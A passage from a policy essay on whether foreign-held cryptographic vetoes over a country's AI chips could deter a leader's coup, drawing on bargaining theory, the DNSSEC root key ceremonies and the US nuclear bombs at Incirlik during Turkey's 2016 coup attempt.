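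Sometimes each side knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to lie about it. In 1904 Russia underestimated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct this by announcing that its army was good, since Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing how it planned to win might have lost it the war. A president who wanted to avoid a refusal would be in much the same position. He would claim that his engineers could open the chips in six months, whether or not it was true. He could prove it by opening one in front of the keyholders, but then they would know which flaw to repair. The keyholders would want to seem more willing to refuse than they were. Both sides might learn the truth only after the licence had lapsed.

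The other reason is that a state may be unable to bind itself to keep a bargain. Fearon's main case is preventive war. Suppose state A has a probability p₁ of winning a war this year and a higher probability p₂ from next year on. State B would happily accept a promise that A won't exploit its new strength, but nobody can enforce the promise. B then attacks now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is the weight that both states give to next year relative to this one, and c is what a war would cost B, in units of one year's control of everything in dispute. With δ at 0.9, a rise in A's chances from 50% to 55% never leads B to attack. A rise from 50% to 60% does, unless the war would cost B at least four years' worth of the whole prize. (The numbers are again invented.) Fearon stresses that B need not fear that A will ever attack it. B fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger.

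Norland's keyholders could be in A's position. If the economy relies more on the locked compute each year, their power over Norland grows, and they can't reliably promise to use it only against coups. A government that expected this might seize the data centre early, while the economy could still withstand an interruption, even if it didn't believe anyone was about to refuse a licence. If Norland's engineers are quietly learning to open the chips, however, the keyholders are losing power. A refusal today would leave the president with 1.4, but a refusal after he has prepared would leave him with 12.2. Keyholders who noticed the preparations would have a reason to refuse immediately, so a government that prepares only to protect itself against blackmail could provoke a refusal.

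Fearon describes a related problem that arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused to give them up, largely because it did not trust him to stop there. Both governments wanted to avoid the war that followed. The keys to a country's compute resemble those islands, since whoever gets them is better placed in every later dispute. Powell (2006) argues that a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, explains all of Fearon's commitment problems.

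If so, smaller steps should help. Fearon notes that war over territory becomes possible only if even the smallest practicable transfer sharply changes the odds of winning. Norland could put a tenth of its chips under foreign keys and see how the keyholders behaved before adding more. Keyholders could also limit their own future power by building in some computation that they can never switch off, as the engineering papers propose. Gradual steps would not help much against a sudden shift, such as the discovery of a software flaw that unlocks every chip at once. AI might also cause sudden shifts. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to rival states and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one of them builds superintelligence.

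Fearon's theory fits a power grab imperfectly because it treats each state as a single actor. He deliberately sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Norland's president is such a leader. If hospitals close when the licence lapses, their patients suffer, and he may count this as a small loss or as useful propaganda. V and C are therefore his own gains and losses, which outsiders will find harder to estimate than the country's. He might also have nothing to bargain with, since the keyholders want him to give up the one thing he is trying to keep. Fearon suggests that rivals may be unable to divide an issue such as which prince sits on a throne, though he thinks side payments usually get round the problem. Exile with a pension is a side payment, but a president who expected his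 successors to prosecute him might not trust the offer.

Even an accurate model would not predict what a particular president will do. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one dispute ended in war is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. If the two sides could foresee exactly how a conflict would go, they would presumably settle, so conflict starts because of something at least one of them didn't foresee. A more basic difficulty is that we can't learn from a bargaining model how long a rebuild would take (T) or how likely a foreign regulator is to refuse (q). The model can only show that these are the facts that matter most here.

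### Compute as a hostage

Rulers who couldn't bind themselves by a promise used to hand over hostages. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). The paper distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from threats, which are one side's attempts to gain an advantage over a rival. Both mostly involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse.

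A foreign-held veto could be either a hostage or a threat. If Norland chooses to buy chips that run only with foreign signatures, it offers its own compute as a hostage for its good behaviour, presumably in return for something such as access to better chips or a share in a joint project. If foreign suppliers impose the lock, the veto is a threat. The hardware would be the same, but Norland would have more to lose by breaking the arrangement if it had chosen it for what it got in return.

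A hostage works best if it is valuable to the giver and useless to the holder, who then has no reason to keep it once the promise is fulfilled. Locked chips meet this standard fairly well, because a foreign regulator can't run anything on a data centre in Norland. They meet it less well if the keyholder's own AI companies would gain customers when Norland's chips stopped working.

The holder must also be willing to harm the hostage. One sceptical summary of Williamson's paper rejects his argument because the holder will decide whether to kill the hostage by what is rational at the time, whatever anyone promised beforehand. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells how John Marshall gave King Stephen of England his second son, William, to guarantee an agreement, then broke it and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had William's brother, and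 the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill William, who eventually went home.

Stephen misjudged both his own resolve and the boy's value to his father, and foreign keyholders could make the same two mistakes. They might prove unwilling to stop a country's compute when the time comes. Or they might refuse and then discover that the president has a second data centre, or engineers who can soon replace the first. The sceptical objection is a good reason to doubt bare promises of refusal, but not to conclude that hostages are useless. The arrangement has to make refusal the easier choice at the time.

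### Whether a veto works only once

According to the *single-use* argument, once a keyholder with several hosts stops one country's compute, every other host sees how exposed it is and starts to replace the locked hardware. The keyholder can foresee this, so it hesitates to use the veto. Hosts notice the hesitation and stop worrying about the veto.

The best-known academic basis for this is Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). It studies how a state can coerce others through shared networks, such as those for payments, if it has authority over the hubs that most traffic passes through. The state can watch the traffic, and it can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman warn that the more a state exploits this position, the more others will try to isolate themselves from the network or reshape it to be less vulnerable. States that only fear being targeted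 may do the same. But they also say that states stay in a network as long as leaving would be worse for them than staying, and they don't claim to predict precisely what any state will do.

Farrell and Newman expect the most rapid change if allies leave, because America's allies in western Europe are the most likely to control important hubs or to be able to build credible alternatives. A foreign veto over AI compute would probably start among allies too, so its hosts might include the countries best able to replace it. Companies that profit from the existing arrangement would resist, and Farrell and Newman expect a state's ability to break away to depend partly on its independence from those companies.

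The single-use argument combines two opposing effects. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible, although it can also make others less cooperative. In the model, one refusal would raise q for every other host and give each of them a reason to reduce T. Suppose a refusal in Norland raises the other hosts' estimate of q from 30% to 80%, and they all prepare. A plotter in one of those countries could expect 17.2 from his plan before the refusal and 14.6 afterwards, with the preparation already paid for, so using the veto has made it slightly stronger. He would gain from the Norland refusal only if his country had cut its rebuild time to less than about 2.3 months. If it had replaced the locked chips completely, he could expect the full 24, the same as with no veto.

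On these numbers, a veto is single-use only if hosts come close to replacing it entirely, but the keyholder still has a reason to hesitate before refusing. An unprepared plotter loses 22.6 from a refusal and a prepared one only 11.8, so the keyholder loses almost half its hold over every other host that prepares. If it mainly wants those hosts to stay dependent, it would rather they estimate the chance of refusal at just below 46%, where preparation isn't quite worth the money. Such a keyholder benefits from doubt about whether it would refuse, which should worry people who rely on it to stop a coup.

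One reply to the single-use argument is that one use may be enough. If a refusal prevents a dictatorship that might have lasted for decades, it is worth losing the veto afterwards. But the keyholder may disagree, since a government with leverage over ten countries may want to save it for a worse emergency. The reply is most convincing when the crisis is sudden and obvious, which an executive coup may never be.

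Hesitation matters less if refusal requires no action. An expiring licence partly achieves this, because a keyholder who can't decide has in effect refused. Keyholders could also agree in advance not to sign unless, say, independent observers certify that an election took place on time. Under such a rule, King Stephen would have had to give an order to save William rather than to have him killed. Fearon's model suggests a further benefit, since a declining state that could commit itself to fight later would have no need to attack now. But keyholders who could bind themselves so firmly would also raise q to nearly one for a plotter, who would then be willing to spend up to 10.8 on preparation. And a clever president would try to obey the letter of the rule, for example by holding the election after jailing his opponents.

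Keyholders also need the legal power to refuse. The European Union has considerable potential influence over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, but Farrell and Newman found that it had controlled SWIFT only when its member states, prodded by the United States, agreed unanimously on sanctions. A regulator that needed a similar consensus to withhold a signature would be a weak keyholder, however many keys there were. If it needed that consensus to sign, disagreement among its members would stop the chips.

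Finally, hosts may learn the lesson but be unable to act on it. If preparation cost more than 10.8, no host in the model would prepare, even one certain of a refusal. This might be realistic while few countries can make advanced chips, but less so as more countries learn to make them. Farrell and Newman describe leverage eroding slowly in some cases, which would leave the keyholder with useful power for years after the first refusal.

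### Two blocs with something to lose

The closest published model concerns rival powers. Aarne and Petrie ask whether two major states or blocs would keep an agreement to limit dangerous AI development when either could secretly break it to try to win the race. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 for each bloc. If one breaks it, the race resumes. With probability d, the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI, and both get nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the loser gets nothing. If p is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, the expected value of cheating is W(1 − d)p, and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1.

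Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning is worth at most 1.5 times the status quo (W) and that the risk of catastrophe (d) is at least 10%. The agreement is then stable if the first bloc to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. (Their main text says *at least* 1.5 times, but the inequality and their appendix require *at most*.) If W is 1.5 and d is above one third, a bloc would keep the agreement even if it were certain to win any race that ended safely.

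The value of W is the weakest part of the model. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared only about keeping its present position would put W near 1, and one that valued every extra piece of territory or wealth equally would put it somewhere between 2 and 10. At 2, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement fails if the first state to cheat has more than a 56% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this sensitivity, and also that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating somewhat more attractive than the model implies.

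Aarne and Petrie also compare agreements that chips enforce with agreements that chips only help to verify, and conclude that verification would probably be more stable. Under verification, each side can see what the other is doing but neither is physically restrained, so a bloc that catches its rival cheating can resume its own work at once, and the cheat's chance of winning stays close to 50%. If chip locks bind both sides and one has secretly learned to open them, the cheat can build up a lead while the other remains locked. A verified agreement could collapse suddenly into a very dangerous race, although fear of that race might itself discourage cheating. Aarne and Petrie would favour locks if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring decisive victory, but they did not find this plausible when they wrote in April 2025.

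None of this transfers directly to Norland. The model has two roughly equal blocs, both under restraint, while a host may be the only party whose chips are locked. Its keyholders would not be racing against it, and they could not respond to a seizure by opening locks of their own. With verification alone, they could learn that the president was using his compute for a coup, but they would need another way to stop him. Verification could still be useful alongside a lock, because if inspectors caught the preparations early, the keyholders could refuse while refusing could still help.

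Aarne and Petrie suggest an arrangement closer to a veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' compute through licences. They would not expect blocs to use this power regularly, but it would give a state that was falling behind some leverage to slow the leader or obtain a share of its technology. They compare it to a less explosive form of the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under that scheme, states respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks on its projects to strikes on its data centres.

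Williamson would call mutual vetoes reciprocal, and they should make blackmail less likely, since the victim can threaten the same thing in return. They would also protect a president who was seizing power. If Norland held a key to its keyholders' compute, its president could threaten to stop their chips if they refused to renew his licence, and they might well sign. MacAskill's plan has this feature, because the United States would also have access to the kill switches. An American president who wanted to take over the project could threaten to switch off the data centres in the other founding countries.

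## A working system with keyholders from many countries

The system that guards the DNSSEC root key, which secures the internet's system of names, gives some evidence of how real keyholders behave, which bargaining models cannot show. People from many countries have helped to guard the key since 2010, and it is stored at two sites, both in the United States. This seems to be the closest existing case of foreign keyholders on a host's soil, although the foreigners have much less power than the word "keyholder" suggests.

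### What the root key does

When someone types a web address, a computer called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). An attacker who forges the reply can send the user to a fake bank website. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to DNS, lets the resolver check a digital signature on the reply. The resolver checks a name ending in .org against a key that belongs to .org, and checks that key against the root key at the top of DNS. It has to take the root key on trust, so it stores a copy of the public half, called the trust anchor.

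ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the root through its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions (ICANN, 2026). An ICANN affiliate operates the root key, formally the root zone key signing key (KSK). The American company Verisign operates a second key, which signs the list of top-level domains such as .org and .br. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the root key may sign only the set of keys for the root, including Verisign's, so the people who guard the root key have no say over what is on the list.

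### Inside a ceremony

The operator usually holds four signing ceremonies a year, divided between Culpeper in Virginia and El Segundo in California. Before each one, Verisign generates its signing keys for a coming quarter and sends the operator the public halves to sign.

ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes the barriers that participants pass at a ceremony. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together. Two safe security controllers then give access to the signing device and a set of deposit boxes. The device is a sealed computer that contains the private key, never connects to a network, and can destroy the key if it detects tampering.

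Each site has seven *crypto officers*, and at least three must attend. They unlock their deposit boxes with metal keys and take out the smartcards that activate the device. Staff insert the cards one at a time. The published policy sets the PIN for every card to 11223344, so anyone with the device and three cards can activate it. Three officers must stay while the device is active. In total, at least seven people in four different roles must take part.

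ICANN staff do the signing, following a script. The policy limits each signature to 21 days, so covering a quarter takes at least five consecutive signatures, all produced at one ceremony. In effect, the internet relies on signatures that the keyholders must renew every quarter. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a list going back to 2010, shows that the ceremony of 16 July 2025 covered October to December. If the keyholders had refused that day, the existing signatures would have lasted until the end of September, about eleven weeks.

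*Signing the root in public* (2025), a serving keyholder's account on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, describes how the outsiders check seals and serial numbers, watch every step, and confirm that the staff follow the script. ICANN also streams the ceremony live.

### Who the keyholders are

IANA calls the outsiders *trusted community representatives*. They are volunteers from the technical community who apply by sending in a statement of interest, and they do not represent governments. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign may serve.

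Besides the crypto officers, there are seven *recovery key share holders*, who have no part in routine signing but would be needed if every signing device failed. Each holds one share of a key that encrypts the backup copies of the root key. The practice statement confirms that five of the seven must combine their shares to reconstruct that key, though it names crypto officers as an alternative for the newer signing devices.

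As of 17 November 2026, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* gives a country code after each name but does not specify whether the code means nationality or residence.

| | Crypto officers | Recovery key share holders |
|---|---|---|
| Number serving | 14 (seven per site) | 7 |
| What each holds | A key to a deposit box inside the facility | A share of the key that encrypts the backups |
| Quorum | 3 of 7 at the site | 5 of 7 |
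| Refusals needed to block | 5 at the site | 3 |
| Listed under the United States | 1 | 2 |
| Listed under other countries | 13 | 5 |

The 21 people come from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka, Iceland and China. Dmitry Burkov, a Russian, was a crypto officer from 2010 to 2023. Another 12 are backups without a current role, and five of them are listed under the United States.

The foreign officers therefore have a veto in principle. Five refusals stop a ceremony, and Culpeper has six foreign officers and El Segundo seven. Stopping the signing altogether would take five refusals at each site, because otherwise the operator could move the ceremony to the other site, across the country. However, the policy requires only that crypto officers come from separate organisations, with no rule on nationality. The current spread of countries comes from how ICANN chooses volunteers.

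### What soldiers could do in Culpeper

Suppose an American president wanted to use the root key and sent soldiers to the Virginia site. The policy requires each facility to store everything needed to activate its signing devices. This protects against lost luggage and missed flights, but the soldiers would therefore find the device, the cards and the deposit boxes in one building. The officers' metal keys would be in Stockholm or Harare, but the soldiers could drill the boxes open. The device's defences against tampering would matter little, because someone with three valid cards has no need to tamper with it. Nothing in the published rules suggests that the foreign officers could physically prevent any of this.

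The recovery key share holders could not stop the soldiers by refusing to cooperate, even though they hold real cryptographic shares outside the facilities, because the working devices do not need those shares. Exactly five of the holders are foreigners, enough to reconstruct the backup encryption key without any American. But they would have nothing to decrypt with it abroad, because the encrypted backups are in the same two buildings in the United States, and the policy forbids taking them out while the key is in use.

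The government could also close the sites. The keyholder writing for APNIC worries that official restrictions on access could prevent foreign representatives from doing their job, and asks whether ICANN should open similar facilities elsewhere, perhaps near its offices in Geneva or Singapore.

The foreign holders can then only watch for misuse and warn the public, relying on their reputations to be believed. They can also refuse to attend a ceremony and say why. If soldiers had secretly used the device between ceremonies, the keyholders might find a broken seal or a drilled box at the next one. Their warning could be powerful, because a resolver trusts the root key only as long as its operator leaves that key installed. Operators in other countries could install a different trust anchor, or stop checking signatures until the problem was fixed. The main check on the American government is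 therefore the freedom of thousands of resolver operators to stop trusting the key, and the keyholders mainly help by telling them when to do so.

The system's designers evidently had a different threat in mind. According to ICANN's practice statement, the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. At that rate, the chance that three or more of a site's seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, and the rest of the protection comes from the other roles. This calculation assumes that one person's dishonesty is independent of another's, which is reasonable for bribery or carelessness. It doesn't cover a government that gives all the staff the same order at once.

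### When the keyholders could not come

The first of the system's two practical tests in 2020 was a broken lock. APNIC's author recalls a failed safe lock that held up a ceremony for two days, presumably the failure that delayed ceremony 40 in February. IANA's list dates that ceremony to 16 February, more than six weeks before the quarter for which it signed keys began on 1 April.

The pandemic was a harder test, because the officers could not travel. On 7 April 2020, the operator revised its emergency rules to allow a longer signing period. Ceremony 41 followed on 23 April and signed keys for three quarters instead of one, up to the end of March 2021. Ceremony 42, in February 2021, covered another three quarters. ICANN later said that COVID-19 had temporarily forced remote-only attendance. The officers could not open their deposit boxes remotely, so the staff must have used keys the officers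 had sent ahead or drilled the boxes open.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers the loss of access to either the crypto officers or the facilities. If the officers are unavailable but a facility is accessible, the operator should first try to reschedule the key ceremony. If there is no time, the staff film the ceremony and drill open the officers' safe deposit boxes. Where circumstances permit, officers can send their keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. If neither facility is accessible, the operator makes a temporary root key on another device at another location and publishes a new trust anchor.

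As continuity planning, this has worked very well. IANA's list shows 62 consecutive signed quarters, from the third quarter of 2010 to the last of 2025. That is good evidence that foreign keyholders need not halt ordinary work, which is one of the main worries about a veto over compute. But the same emergency rules mean the keyholders have no real veto, because the rules treat an officer who refuses the same as one who is ill, and the operator decides when to use the drill.

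When a signatory fails to respond, the root key's operator goes ahead without them. If Norland's data centre had a similar rule, the president could declare the foreign regulators unavailable and renew his own licence. Without such a rule, a pandemic or a cut cable might stop the hospitals. One solution would be an emergency rule that allows only a limited amount of computation, like the baseline in the FlexHEG papers.

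Signing in advance creates another weakness. The last signatures from ceremony 41 covered a period that ended more than eleven months later. The normal policy forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, so in such an emergency the operator stores the extra ones and releases them as they come due. This requires the agreement of the operator, Verisign and their executives. Once the officers have helped to make the signatures, they have no say over their release. A president who expected trouble could use an epidemic, real or exaggerated, to ask foreign keyholders for a year of licences in advance. If the licences were stored in Norland, the keyholders could not stop him during that year by refusing to sign new ones.

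The keyholders also don't control the rules. A committee of representatives from ICANN and its affiliate can amend the practice statement, immediately if it thinks this is necessary to stop a security breach. The foreign officers have no vote on the committee, whereas foreign holders of a veto over compute would need a say in rule changes.

### Changing the root key

The planned change of root key in October 2026 gives a rough idea of how long it would take to move to another key if the world lost confidence in the American-held one. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the operator generated the new key in April 2024 and published it on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update themselves accept a new key after thirty days if the old key has signed for it throughout. Most could therefore have trusted the new key by 10 February 2025, but the operator waited another twenty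 months before using it. Shortly before the switch, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send in data had adopted it.

The switch went ahead on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had finished as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was looking into them. The operator is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it in March.

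The 2024-2026 change of the root zone's key-signing key (KSK) was only the second since the system began, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes. The first came a year late, in October 2018. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by staff of Verisign and ICANN, says they used the extra year to contact software developers and resolver operators who had not yet moved to the new key.

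The automatic method would be unsafe if a government had seized the old key, because it relies on that key to authenticate the new one. The government could introduce a key of its own, and after thirty days many resolvers would accept it unless somebody intervened. The wait would give the foreign keyholders time to raise the alarm. Everyone who wanted to stop trusting the seized key would first have to agree on another trust anchor, then install it by hand or through a software update. Large operators could probably switch within days, while neglected machines might take years, but nobody has tried such a change.

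### ICANN and the Russian domains

In February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru, and to shut down the root servers located in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused in early March, saying that ICANN was neutral, that its task was to keep the internet working, and that its agreed policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative.

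The crypto officers, who still included Burkov at the time, had no part in this. Removing .ru would have meant changing the list of domains. Verisign signs that list with its key, and the officers do not approve it at the signing ceremonies.

ICANN's refusal bears directly on the choice of keyholders for AI compute. ICANN had some central control over a global system, and when the victim of an invasion asked it to use that control, it decided that its duty was not to. If ICANN or a similar body held a key to Norland's data centre, the president might reasonably expect it to keep signing even if an election were cancelled. In the earlier model, the chance of the keyholder refusing to sign would be low, so the veto would deter very little.

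The comparison with ICANN has limits. Disconnecting .ru would have required ICANN to take drastic action, and would have cut ordinary Russians off from domain names they used every day. Unlike ICANN, a keyholder for compute could refuse simply by letting a licence expire, and might have a rule agreed in advance that told it when to do so. ICANN also made its own decision, whereas a keyholder under sanctions orders from its home government might not be free to decide.

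However, much of what makes a technical body acceptable to a host also makes it a poor guard against a coup. States with little else in common accept ICANN's role partly because they expect it not to take sides. If it had removed .ru, other governments would have had a strong reason to build a separate root, much as we would expect from the single-use argument. It is not obvious who could be neutral enough for a host to accept as a keyholder for its AI compute, yet willing to take sides against a coup by shutting it off.

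### How far the comparison carries

Foreigners have been keyholders at the US facilities that hold the root key from the start. *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo et al., 2010) set out the rules, following specific requirements of the US Department of Commerce. This is a weak precedent for a powerful host accepting foreign keyholders, because the American government gave up very little. The foreigners could watch the key but could not keep it from anyone prepared to use force. In return, the government got a system that other countries were more willing to trust. IANA still gives confidence and acceptance among the wider internet community as the reason for inviting outsiders.

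The designs for AI chips are stronger than the root key system in one respect. The root key is a single key kept in the United States, and the foreign keyholders control access to it. In the FlexHEG design, keyholders could keep their private keys in their own countries. Soldiers who seized Norland's data centre would find only the signatures already delivered, and would have to break the chips' protection or persuade the foreign keyholders to sign.

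But AI compute lacks the main restraint on the host of the root key, which is that everyone else can stop using it. A trust anchor is a short piece of data, and an operator who distrusts it can easily replace it. In the Norland case, the president's own chips check the signatures, and the lock is useful only if he *cannot* change which keys they trust. DNSSEC can leave that choice with the owner because the owner wants authentic answers and checks them for his own protection. An AI lock has to work against the owner's wishes, so the root key's long record is almost no evidence of whether such a lock would hold.

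The output of AI compute is also much less public. Anyone can check the signatures a ceremony produces, so engineers around the world would see large-scale misuse of the root key. A licence for Norland's chips would be just as easy to check, but it would not show what the president did with the chips.

Finally, a refusal to sign would do far less damage to the domain name system than a refusal could do to a country's compute. If the root signatures expired, resolvers that check them would begin to reject replies, and many users would lose access. The disruption would be serious, but the addresses would still exist, and operators could restore access by turning off checking. A country whose chips had stopped would have to rebuild. A veto over compute is therefore a more serious threat to a would-be dictator than anything the crypto officers could do.

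## Foreign-controlled weapons on a host's soil

The foreign volunteers who look after the internet's root key have no guards and could not stop soldiers from using it. The United States protects its nuclear bombs at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, much more strongly, with coded locks and American troops. The Turkish Air Force runs the base, and Turkey controls its airspace and mains electricity. In July 2016 part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government, and some of the plotters worked from Incirlik.

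### Incirlik in July 2016

On the night of 15 July, Turkish F-16s bombed the parliament. A Turkish tanker aircraft had taken off from Incirlik to refuel them, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016), which draws on interviews that Americans at the base gave to two newspapers. The newspaper Yeni Şafak reported that the base's commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, had ordered seven tankers to get ready and that three refuelled aircraft. Its account rests partly on statements by accused officers, which may be unreliable.

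Turkey cut commercial power to Incirlik Air Base at about 7:30 on Saturday morning and closed the surrounding airspace, according to Stars and Stripes' *Power at Incirlik Air Base off for third day after Turkish coup* (2016). American warplanes were still over Syria and Iraq when the control tower lost power, though generators soon restored it. The closure halted American air strikes launched from the base against Islamic State. Daily Sabah's *Commercial electric power restored at Incirlik Air Base in Turkey* (2016) attributed the closure to concern about the refuelling. A Turkish official quoted by Fortune (2016) said that joint operations would continue once Turkey was sure that nobody would use the base for further attacks.

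Van walked across the tarmac and asked the Americans for asylum. They refused, reportedly because Incirlik was Turkish soil and they could do nothing for him. Turkish police arrested him and about a dozen others. *Turkey rounds up plotters after thwarting anti-Erdogan coup* (Akkoc, 2016) cites newspapers that date the arrests to Saturday, but Stars and Stripes dates them to Sunday.

The airspace reopened on Sunday, after about 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top officers at Incirlik Air Base arrested in Turkey coup attempt* (2016). In *Pentagon press secretary comments on situations in Turkey*, Cook (2016) said flights had resumed and the power cut had not affected operations. But mains power returned only on Friday 22 July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base*, so the base ran on generators for nearly a week.

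The practical effects were small. An Air Force spokesman told Military Times that slightly fewer sorties had left Incirlik between 16 and 19 July (*Incirlik has power again but Turkey mission faces uncertain future*, 2016). He also said the power cut had forced the base to ration water, but a sergeant who was there said nobody had rationed anything.

Turkish police drove onto the base several times in the following days to make arrests, but they did not question Americans or search American buildings. In late July protesters outside the base called for it to close. President Erdogan accused a senior American general of siding with the plotters, which the general denied. In early August General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking American officer, visited Turkey mainly to get assurances about access, and said afterwards that the United States would have all the access it needed.

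### Use, theft and loss of access

The American military does not say whether it keeps nuclear weapons at Incirlik. Woolf (2016), in the Congressional Research Service note *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, cites unofficial reports of about 50 air-dropped B61 bombs. The bombs reportedly sit in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, behind double fences with cameras and intrusion detectors. American forces guard this inner zone. In the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up*, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that about 130 people there had the sole job of defending the bombs. Each bomb reportedly also has a coded lock, called a permissive action link (PAL).

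The vaults, fences and guards mainly protect against theft, while the permissive action link (PAL) protects against unauthorized use and matters most if the other layers fail. Experts disagreed about how well it would work. Wesley Clark, a former NATO commander, told the Los Angeles Times that a captured bomb would be as useless as a block of concrete. Robert Peurifoy, who designed the first such controls for weapons in Europe, said, "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud." He thought the controls would only delay a thief.

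Clark and Peurifoy may have had different lengths of time in mind. Rofer (2016), in *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?*, suggests that thieves might defeat a PAL within weeks or months, while well-equipped pursuers hunted them. (She spent 35 years at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory but had no special knowledge of Incirlik.) Woolf similarly describes the controls as a way to delay an intruder until security forces can regain control.

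None of these layers protects against loss of access. Turkey stopped American flights and cut off mains power without going near the vaults. Clark thought the United States could remove the bombs quickly if the situation worsened, but the same crisis that might have made removal necessary had led Turkey to close the airspace a transport aircraft would have needed.

There is no documented attempt by the plotters or the government to take the weapons. A spokesman for the American command in Europe, quoted by Fighter Sweep, said that all American assets in Turkey were under control and that "there was no attempt to challenge that status". Woolf reports that most experts considered the bombs generally secure. But Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted by Roth in *Nuclear Security in Turkey*, saw more reason to worry than in Turkey's earlier coups, because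 the government had accused the United States of complicity, closed the airspace and cut the power. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Stimson Center, a think tank, called it an "unanswerable question" whether the United States could have kept control.

Both readings can be right, since the first is mostly about theft and the second is partly about access. Rofer separates the danger that plotters might steal a bomb in the confusion from the danger that forces loyal to the government might overrun the storage area. She argues that theft was very unlikely and says she cannot fully address the danger of an overrun, partly because the relevant facts are classified. That second danger is the important one for a veto over AI compute, and there is much less public evidence about it.

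### A coup against the government

Nothing in these accounts suggests that American custody of the bombs influenced the outcome of the coup attempt. The plotters relied on Turkish fighters and tankers, which the American locks on the bombs could not disable. Neither the plotters nor the government had an obvious use for a thermonuclear bomb. Turkey's control over the base probably mattered more, since closing the airspace and arresting the commander made it harder to fly another tanker in support of the coup.

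The July 2016 coup attempt is also weak evidence about a power grab by a government, which is the case a foreign-held veto is meant for. The American guards at Incirlik and the Turkish government shared an interest in keeping the plotters away from the bombs. If a president is using his own state to take power illegitimately, as in the invented case of Norland, the lock has to resist the people who control the airspace, the mains power and the outer gate.

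The aftermath is a little closer to that case. Erdogan's government arrested more than 150 generals and admirals and shut the military academies, and by 2019 critics of the deployment were describing his rule as increasingly authoritarian. The bombs gave the United States no visible influence over these events. The United States needed Incirlik for its war against Islamic State, and Dunford had come with a request. But this was hardly a fair test of a veto, because the United States had never presented the bombs as a safeguard for Turkish democracy, and Turkey would not have lost any working service if they had been removed.

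### Taking the bombs out

The question of whether to remove the bombs came up again in October 2019, when Turkey invaded northern Syria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent*, by Kristensen, quotes a New York Times report that American officials had reviewed plans to evacuate them. One official said the weapons were now "essentially Erdogan's hostages". According to that report, flying them out would effectively end the alliance, while leaving them would prolong a danger that the United States should have removed years earlier.

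Kristensen wanted the bombs out of Turkey before the United States had to evacuate them under fire. He thought relations with Turkey would deteriorate whether the bombs stayed or not. He also doubted that a withdrawal would lead other host countries to ask for the same, because none had done so when the United States withdrew its bombs from Greece in 2001 and from England in 2006. Satellite photographs from December 2017 and March 2019 showed a large transport aircraft outside the nuclear storage area with armoured vehicles around it. He thought this was either a movement of weapons or a rehearsal for one.

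In the same article, Kristensen dismissed rumours that the bombs had already been removed and kept his estimate of about 50. Kristensen and Korda (2021), in *Nuclear Notebook*, lowered it to about 20. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2023) also estimated 20, out of about 100 in Europe. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, still put the European total at about 100 in February 2026. These are all outside estimates, and the lower figure could reflect better information as well as removals. If the United States did remove more than half the bombs, it did so without ending the alliance, so the choice the official described in 2019 may have been less stark than it sounded.

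### Why the locks exist

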